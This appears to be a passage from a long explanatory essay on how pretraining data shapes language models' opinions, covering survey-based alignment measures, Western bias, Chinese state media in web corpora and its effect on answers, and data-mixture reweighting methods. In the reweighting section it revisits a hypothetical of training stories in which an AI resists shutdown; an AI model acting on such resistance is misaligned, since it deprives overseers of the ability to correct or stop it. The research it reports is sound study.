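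One of the weaker steps in the argument is inferring which views a corpus contains from who wrote it. A site used mostly by young men may or may not contain much misogyny. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist opinions are more common in English training data than in the American and British populations, but they did not count such opinions in either.

Critics also expect the model to amplify the corpus's imbalance. Matching the corpus's frequencies would only reproduce the imbalance. Amplifying it takes something more, such as always picking the most likely word, which turns a 70 per cent majority into 100 per cent. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes machine translation systems that chose the masculine *président* disproportionately often when translating "president" into French. After repeated rounds of training, the rare feminine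 plural *présidentes* vanished.

### From survey answers to a distance

Researchers can check whether a model's answers favour some groups by asking it questions that pollsters have already put to people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers give the model each question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They then set aside the refusal option and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

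Suppose a survey question asks how much people worry about crime. The model gives the four answer letters probabilities of 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and the other 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't answers. Dividing each of the four probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives the model's column below.

| Answer | Model | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
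| Not much | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Not at all | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the least work needed to turn one column into another, counting the probability moved times the number of answers it moves past. To match Group Y, 0.10 has to move down one step, so W is 0.10. To match Group X, 0.15 has to move two steps and another 0.15 three steps, so W is 0.75. With N answers, the score for a question is

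alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

which gives 0.97 for Group Y and 0.75 for Group X. Averaging over all the questions gives the model's alignment with each group. The measure respects the order of the answers: if everyone in a group worries a great deal, a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all".

A high alignment score can mean that a model resembles a group, or only that the model is undecided and the group is divided. For example, a model that had learned nothing about crime and gave every answer a probability of 0.25 would score 0.97 with Group X.

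### The first comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All nine were further from the American public in their opinions than any of the 60 groups was. For most of the models, the mismatch was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

The base models best matched the opinions of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback best matched those of liberal, educated and well-off people. This change appears in two of OpenAI's models.

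| Alignment with | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal people | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Incomes under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The second model reverses the order within each pair, but it is further than the first from all four groups, including those it supposedly favours. On most questions it put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. Liberals disagree with one another, so the model's answers were closer to the most common liberal answer than to the range of answers liberals give.

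Every model, including the base models, had low alignment with people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers, which fits the argument about who writes online. The base models' closeness to poorer Americans fits it less well, although the weakness in the measure makes that result hard to interpret.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic assistant, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of answers. The assistant's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy,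 it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. This was closer to the share of Americans who chose the economy (41 per cent) than to the share of Russians (83 per cent), but well below both.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early comparison of five GPT models with national surveys, in which all five came closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, recounts that *Which Humans?*, an early study from a Harvard team, also found a Western lean.

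### Current models on the map of values

Researchers often plot World Values Survey results on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (a concern with economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (which includes tolerance, gender equality and personal freedom). *The Economist* placed 25 leading models on this map in 2026, and Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the results at length. Most models were more secular and more self-expressive than even the Western democracies. On questions from a survey of American voters, most leaned left, and all but one favoured affirmative action for women and minorities.

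These results support the charge of a Western bias but don't reflect the misogyny and white supremacy that Bender and colleagues expected in the data. Post-training discourages bigotry, so a finished model may not express it even if the corpus contained it.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) against survey results from 40 countries. Outsiders can't read token probabilities from commercial models, so the team asked each model to state the percentages ten times per question and averaged them. When the question named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. However, no single answer can be close to all 40 countries, and even one at the exact centre of the map would be 0.40 units from a country on average. The models'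 defaults are off-centre, but by less than the raw distances suggest.

The study also provides a test of value-lock. Daryani and colleagues named a country but no year in the prompt, then looked for the past survey that best matched the model's answer. On average, the best match for Gemini was 4.5 years older than the latest survey, and the best match for Claude was 7.0 years older. Stating the year of the latest survey did not bring the answers closer to that survey's results.

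That looks like the lag Bender and colleagues predicted, but it isn't simply a bias towards less inclusive views. Most of the countries had become more secular and more self-expressive over the period, so a model that was only out of date would place them too low on both axes. Claude and GPT-5.5 placed countries slightly too low on the secular axis and too high on self-expression. Qwen placed them too high on both.

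### Wording, refusals and naming a country

People seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and critics object that forced choices produce opinions that depend on the wording. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the prompt format and the order of the answers. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports that when researchers gave 16 newer, leading models the same political test dozens of times, reordering and rewording the questions hardly changed the results.

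Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in four ways. They translated the question, added that the user came from a certain country, told the model to answer as someone from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured how far each version moved the model's answer from its ordinary English one towards the answers people in that country had given.

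| Model | Language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers were initially 0.343 away from the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and asking it for a prediction closed about a fifth of that gap. Translation alone barely changed the gap or widened it, as Durmus and colleagues had found with Russian, Chinese and Turkish.

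These models can therefore represent views other than their default when asked. In Daryani and colleagues' test, naming the country cut the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. A system that learns different frequencies for different contexts should behave this way, because text about Jordan may be a tiny part of a corpus and still determine what the model predicts for a Jordanian. The result weakens the claim that large corpora erase minority views altogether, but it is little evidence against the claim that they set the default. A user who mentions coming from Jordan, without asking for a Jordanian's opinion, gets an answer close to the usual one.

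Models can also produce caricatures when asked to answer as members of a particular group. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent. When they asked how a Russian would answer, the figure rose to 73.9 per cent, although only about 31 per cent of Russians gave that answer, about the same share as in the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues saw the biggest improvements on religion, where national differences are well known. On trust in institutions, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated the trust that Indians report and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

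Models may also decline to answer, which a survey score can hide. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction questions. When *The Economist* asked whether schools should teach children about gender identity, Claude set out the arguments on each side without taking a side.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studies real conversations instead of answers to multiple-choice questions. In each of the 309,815 conversations, a user brought Claude a subjective task. The sample was divided about equally among three models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, were present in each conversation. The researchers then grouped values that tended to occur together into four axes, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

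Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each asked Claude to assess an identical business plan could get different impressions of its quality. The differences between models were small, with 0.38 standard deviations between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the axis from deference to caution. The Decoder notes that the four axes cover only about 15 per cent of the variation left after the controls, and that the model labelling the values came from the family under study. Anthropic also did not compare Claude with any human population, so the study can't show whether the Hindi answers are closer to what Hindi speakers value.

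### Several causes that push the same way

None of these surveys can show what caused a finished model's opinions. The assistant that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned mostly from English text, and most of the people who rated its answers were North Americans. Either fact could explain why it sounded American, even though its written principles included considering perspectives from outside the United States.

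The two 2023 studies seem to disagree about the effect of feedback training. Santurkar and colleagues saw a clear difference between base models and models trained on feedback, whereas Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. Both findings can be right, because Santurkar's team compared groups within the United States and Durmus's team compared countries. Feedback training could shift a model from the opinions of one group of Americans to those of another without moving it closer to the opinions of people in other countries.

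Newer evidence suggests more possible causes. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models, which makes American raters a less complete explanation. Shared English web text could account for this, but so could training on the output of American chatbots. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) raises the possibility that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude carries its writers' culture into the model. Anthropic thinks decisions about character training probably shape the differences between its own models. It lists the amount and kind of text available as possible causes of the differences between languages, but says it doesn't yet know which properties of the training data matter. Progress on that question requires testing the same model before and after post-training, or changing the corpus itself.

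### Choosing text for breadth

Bender and colleagues proposed curation as the remedy. They said developers should decide what to put in, seek out communities that the web under-represents, and collect only as much text as they can document. They took inspiration from movements to decolonise education, which turn to oral histories because written text gives colonial views too much weight. They never argued that web text must produce a narrow model.

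Developers have not accepted the limit on size, but auditors can document part of a very large corpus after the fact with tools like the one Elazar and colleagues built. Developers can curate a corpus of any size for breadth by upsampling under-represented writers, provided their text exists and the filters haven't already removed it.

There is some reason to expect the choice of text to matter. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important, described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and favoured law and order more than those of any leading model. Talkie differs from the leading models in more than its corpus, so this comparison is an illustration, not a controlled test.

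More text from a region may not be enough, though. Four of the five countries that Daryani and colleagues' models placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, most of which have plenty of web text in their own languages. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. When asked to predict local answers, the Arabic model gave answers slightly further from them than its English answers were, while all four large general models moved closer. This doesn't show that regional text is useless, because the comparison measures each model's improvement over its own English answers and the regional models are much smaller.

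Durmus and colleagues proposed adding more multilingual text to pretraining, using more varied raters, and writing more inclusive principles. They offered their survey questions as a way to measure the effect of each change, but did not train models to test the proposals.

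## State-controlled media, traced from the crawl to the chatbot

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the fullest attempt to trace a model's opinions to particular texts, which surveys can't do. The researchers followed news that the Chinese state writes or selects.

China suits this kind of tracing because its Publicity Department sends scripts for newspapers to print, which leaves recognisable wording in the articles. The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and call the combined set state-coordinated media.

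### Scripted wording in an open corpus

The first of their six studies searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, which holds 189 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles, using a measure called cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the formula is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in the page × sequences in the article)

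Suppose a web page has 900 sequences, an article has 400, and they share 120. The similarity is 120/600, or 0.2, which was the researchers' threshold for a match. The page reproduces 30 per cent of the article. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6 per cent involved copying, and the other 94.8 per cent.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Waight and colleagues point out that CulturaX has about 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio may be too high, because removing duplicates can delete a Wikipedia page that another site has copied. When they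 searched for Wikipedia's text by the same method, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

Only 12.2 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a curator who blocked every known state outlet would still keep most of them. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matched pages reproduced passages rather than whole articles. CulturaX was already deduplicated, but that doesn't catch a stock passage inside an otherwise different page.

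### Traces in closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their corpora, so the second study looked for traces in the models themselves. A language model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared often in its training data. The researchers selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many that were typical of the other text. They gave five commercial models the first half of each phrase and compared each model's ending with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than 40 per cent of the characters needed changing to make the two endings match.

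The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, the opening words of the state phrases led to more varied endings, with a median entropy of 0.84 against 0.002 for the web phrases.

A model could still have learned the slogans from company websites without training on a state newspaper. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many papers had printed. The models could recite some of these too, so such articles were very likely in the commercial corpora. This doesn't show that the articles changed any answers, since a model can recite a slogan and still describe the party critically.

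### Adding the text to a model

The third study used continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on added text, to test how state-controlled media affects a model's answers. The researchers started with Llama-2-13b, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and on other Chinese web pages. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length. Each copy was trained on up to 64,000 documents, then given the same short post-training on mostly English instructions and answers. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training.

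After training on just 6,400 scripted documents, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the training had no effect. The figure is the share of comparisons won, so a slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a complete reversal.

Some answers did reverse. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. But all four said that local elections are fair, with the original adding "to a certain extent".

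All three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. This comparison is the study's most useful because it partly separates the effect of the state's wording from that of training on Chinese news in general. The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

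One of *Nature*'s referees objected that a commercial corpus mixes propaganda with neutral and critical text, whereas this model was trained on propaganda in concentrated form. Waight and colleagues replied that commercial corpora also contain a lot of propaganda about leaders and institutions, but they agreed that nobody outside the companies can run the test properly. In Good Authority, they caution that recently added documents influence a model more. The experiment therefore shows that propaganda can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of ChatGPT or Claude.

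When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the shift in favour of the government became smaller. This fits the default version of the thesis, that the corpus matters most where later training gives the least guidance. Commercial models probably receive more Chinese post-training than this Llama model did, so the effect may be weaker in them.

### The same question in two languages

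If commercial models have learned from this material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt. The researchers had put both answers into the same language and removed the labels, so the raters didn't know which was which. On questions about China, the raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, no different from guessing.

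The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more questions and more models. The judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern across the models, so Chinese answers aren't simply more polite about every government.

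The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions real people had asked, and found the gap again. It used 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical. The researchers estimated that only about 1.7 per cent of its Chinese conversations opened with a question or task about Chinese politics. About half of those asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a favourable slant could end up in text that the user passes on.

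These audits show a difference between languages, but several things could cause it. People may write more favourably about their own country without a government script. Developers may have put less effort into post-training in Chinese. Censorship could also produce the gap by deleting criticism, even if no scripted article reached the corpus. English is also not a neutral baseline, so the comparison can't show which answer is more accurate.

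### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study can partly test whether ordinary patriotism is the explanation, because patriotism should have the same effect in free countries. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language, so one government strongly influences the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

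Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, which Claude models tend to avoid. It generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken, so a general tendency to sound more positive in some languages doesn't explain it.

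The result is still a correlation. Countries with a controlled press may also differ from others in wealth, in how much text they have online and in how well models handle their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best fits all of them. That is a good argument that the effect exists, but its size in a commercial model is unknown because nobody has trained the same model with and without the state's text.

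### Newer models

The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated three of the studies on models available in spring 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion site, covers nine of these newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 and China. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

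Messing also reports that the newer models recite far more of the state phrases, but part of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team let the new models write longer replies, told them to continue the text without comment, and accepted a match anywhere in the reply. It is safer to compare state phrases with ordinary web phrases within each model, and the models still recited the state phrases at least as well as the ordinary ones.

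A small gap between a model's answers in two languages can hide a strong slant. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered more favourably in Chinese than in English in only 59 per cent of comparisons on China, because its English answers were already very favourable. When the researchers compared models within the same language, it was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Post-training may also account for much of DeepSeek's slant, since other researchers have found that national bias can arise at that stage.

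A political balance score can also miss the problem. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported a score of 94 per cent on its own test of whether Claude is even-handed. A test run in only one language could not detect a difference between a model's answers in two languages.

### State media from 136 countries

In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues published a much larger inventory in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. They used ratings from the State Media Monitor project to record whether the government controls each outlet's editorial line.

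Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025, mainly because the number of pages from independent state media fell relative to the rest of the crawl. Much of the rise came in a jump in late 2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. Multiplying these shares gives a small rise for controlled outlets, from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of English pages, and a fall for independent ones from 0.22 to about 0.01 per cent.

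The 93 per cent figure depends partly on which year's ratings are used. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the American agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent. The dataset also leaves out private newspapers, which dominate the news in many countries.

State media matter much more in languages with little other text online.

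| Language | State media as a share of web pages | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The figure for Chinese is only 0.2 per cent, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, but most of the Chinese wording had spread to other sites. Their figures for other languages may therefore also understate how widespread official wording is.

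State media can also reach a chatbot's answers without being in its training corpus, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots' Mandarin answers cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while their English answers never cited Sputnik. Li and colleagues gave four older models state-media articles to consult on territorial disputes, and the answers moved towards the publishing country's claims. An audit of a chatbot with web search switched on can't separate the influence of retrieved articles from that of training.

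### Unequal power to write the corpus

These findings complicate the idea that a corpus is a specification without an author, because the officials who script China's news write with a political purpose. They were addressing Chinese readers, and none of them decided how often Claude should praise the party. But their words influence models more than most people's do because so many pages repeat them, as with the repeated stories in the shutdown example. Critics have less influence when censors delete their posts.

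Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal on a subject, repeats its key phrases closely, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. Funding also matters, because state outlets can afford to leave their articles free to read, while newspapers that depend on subscriptions often put theirs behind a paywall.

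Institutions with no propaganda purpose can have the same advantage. Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The models gave the American schedule most often, even for doses where the country's own schedule differed. For those doses, GPT-4o gave the local schedule an estimated 8 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the language's speakers lived in the country, and nearly 17 per cent if 98 per cent did. A health ministry thus has more influence on answers when more of the language's speakers live in its country, but the models still often give American guidance instead.

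Waight and colleagues think states have so far influenced models mostly by accident. Now that the effect is publicly known, governments, companies and campaigners have a reason to publish text meant to influence models, and future corpora may include some of it.

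## Training experiments that reweight or remove sources

The experiment by Waight and colleagues added text to a finished model. Before a model is trained, a curator must decide how much of each source to include in the corpus. Researchers study that decision by training several models that differ only in their data. Most of these experiments are designed to find the mixture that produces the most capable model, but a few measure something closer to a disposition, such as a political lean or a tendency to write abusive text.

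### The mixture as a set of weights

Suppose a curator divides a corpus into K domains, D₁ to D_K, such as web pages, books and code. Each domain gets a weight w_k, and the weights sum to 1. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write the probability that training draws a text x as

p_w(x) = sum over all domains k of w_k p(x | D_k)

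where p(x | D_k) is the probability of drawing x from within domain k. The average training penalty is a weighted sum of the same form, so doubling a domain's weight doubles its influence on the network's adjustments.

Changing the weights on sources can change behaviour much as deleting or copying stories did in the shutdown example. Suppose the AI resists in 90 per cent of the shutdown stories in novels and 30 per cent of those on technology blogs, and that such stories are equally common in both domains. The fitted model resists with probability ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3, or 0.70, if novels get two thirds of the weight, and 0.50 if they get one third.

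That calculation assumes the story's opening gives no clue to its source. If the style reveals the source, an ideal model learns the two frequencies separately and predicts 0.90 in a novel and 0.30 on a blog, whatever the mixture weights. The effect of a mixture on an assistant therefore can't be determined from the weights alone, because it depends on which texts the assistant's conversations resemble.

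### How DoReMi chooses the weights

Developers used to set the weights by intuition or by comparing test scores across many mixtures. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure that needs no test scores. They first train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the existing mixture, then train a proxy model of the same size on batches that draw equally from every domain.

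At each step the program computes every domain's excess loss, which is how much worse the proxy predicts that domain's text than the reference model does. It raises the weights of the domains where the proxy is furthest behind:

new w_k = w_k e^(λ_k) / (sum over all domains j of w_j e^(λ_j))

Here λ_k is the excess loss of domain k, and tokens that the proxy predicts better than the reference model count as zero. With three domains weighted 0.33 each and excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, one step moves the weights to about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. This example omits a small correction that keeps every weight above zero. The new weights determine how strongly each domain's text adjusts the proxy at that step. At the end, Xie and colleagues discard the proxy, average the weights over all its steps and train a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting mixture.

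A high excess loss means that the reference model has learned to predict the text but the proxy hasn't yet. Ordinary loss would be a poor guide, because some text is unpredictable for any model and extra training on it achieves little.

Xie and colleagues tried this on the Pile, whose makers had chosen its weights by judgement.

| Domain of the Pile | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
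| Common Crawl pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Biomedical papers | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest book collection | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. After 75,000 training steps, it matched the accuracy that a model trained on the default mixture reached after 200,000. It also predicted text from every domain better, including domains with reduced weights. Choosing the weights took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large model.

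The procedure multiplied Common Crawl's share more than fivefold, regardless of whose views those pages express. With a proxy model of 1 billion parameters, the biggest increase went to the Reddit-linked pages instead. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search may have several solutions. If some of them are about equally good for prediction, a developer could choose among them on other grounds, including the opinions the resulting models express.

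### Other targets for the mixture

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, replaced the single proxy model with 512 models of 1 million parameters, each trained on a different random mixture. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on Common Crawl text from its mixture weights. The regression can score a million untried mixtures in seconds. They averaged the hundred mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained the large model on the result. The method matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation.

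RegMix assumes that the best data mixtures for tiny models are also the best for large ones, which it calls rank invariance. Across 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual one.

Yuan and colleagues found that the assumption can fail, because the relative importance of some domains reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold. Their method, ByDoRe, keeps a probability distribution over possible mixtures and updates it during training according to how well a proxy model predicts a separate validation set. They report that it matches RegMix's average accuracy with 0.8 per cent of the training compute.

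Since most training text now comes from a single web crawl, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used a language model to help divide web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They then adapted RegMix to find the best mixtures for two tests: MMLU, which consists of exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. The mixture for MMLU had much more science and technology, along with more history, health, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The mixture for HellaSwag had more home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and especially tutorials. A mixture aimed at both tests raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6.

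Wettig and colleagues also showed that quality filters change the mixture of topics and formats even when nobody sets weights. They copied the proportions that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces, but picked pages at random within each group. Matching the proportions alone gave 84 per cent of the filter's gain in average score. The figure was 35 per cent for the DataComp-LM filter, which therefore depends more on which pages it picks within each group.

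| Study | Small models used to set the weights | What the weights optimise |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Two of 280 million parameters | The largest excess loss in any domain |
| Liu and colleagues | 512 of 1 million | Loss on Common Crawl text |
| Wettig and colleagues | 512 of 50 million for each way of dividing the pages | Loss on the correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag |
| Yuan and colleagues | A proxy trained along with the weights | Prediction of a validation set |

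Like the tests behind Olmo 3's mixture, all four targets measure prediction or skill, not any effect on opinions or conduct. That effect could be substantial, because the weights of opinionated sources change a great deal. On the corpus Google used for its PaLM model, DoReMi gave 2 per cent to news and 4 per cent to forums, while weights that Google's researchers had tuned on test scores gave 2 per cent to each.

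In principle, a curator could fit RegMix's regression to predict a different measure, such as the distance between a model's answers and a national survey. But RegMix saves compute by using models of 1 million parameters, which are unlikely to give meaningful survey answers, so that saving would be lost.

### Partisan news and partisan forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether training on news and forum text shifts a model's politics. They took two 2019 models, GPT-2 (which predicts the next word) and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), and continued pretraining them on six corpora of similar size. Three were left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets, and the other three were the same categories from Reddit. They first used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful, because they wanted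 to measure the effect of respectable partisan text.

The researchers measured the result with the political compass, a test of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with the statement.

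Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text to the right. In the most extreme case, left-wing Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the scores to the extremes.

Feng and colleagues then trained copies of the partisan RoBERTa models on the same labelled examples of hate speech. Overall accuracy hardly differed, ranging from 88.3 to 88.8 per cent on one dataset. But the model trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the model trained on right-wing Reddit posts. On hate speech against white people, the right-wing Reddit model did slightly better, scoring 86.9 compared with 86.2. Differences from the partisan text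 therefore persisted after identical later training, although that training taught a classification task and was not meant to change the models' politics.

This is good evidence that a source's politics can carry over into a model, but weaker evidence about mixtures, because the partisan text came last and in concentrated form, as in the Chinese propaganda experiment. Feng and colleagues acknowledge criticisms of the compass, including vague statements, an unclear scoring method and a libertarian bias.

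### What toxicity and quality filters trade away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on altered versions of C4 and the Pile. They filtered some versions with a toxicity classifier trained on comments from online forums, and others with Google's quality filter for PaLM, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia and books. They also reversed each filter to remove the least toxic or the best pages. The table shows how filtering C4 affected question answering.

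| Pages removed from C4 | Data kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, stronger filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, mild filter | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, stronger filter | 76% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained without the most toxic pages generated less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The quality filter improved recognition but increased toxic output. A developer who applies it to raise test scores therefore also changes the kind of text the base model generates, probably without intending to.

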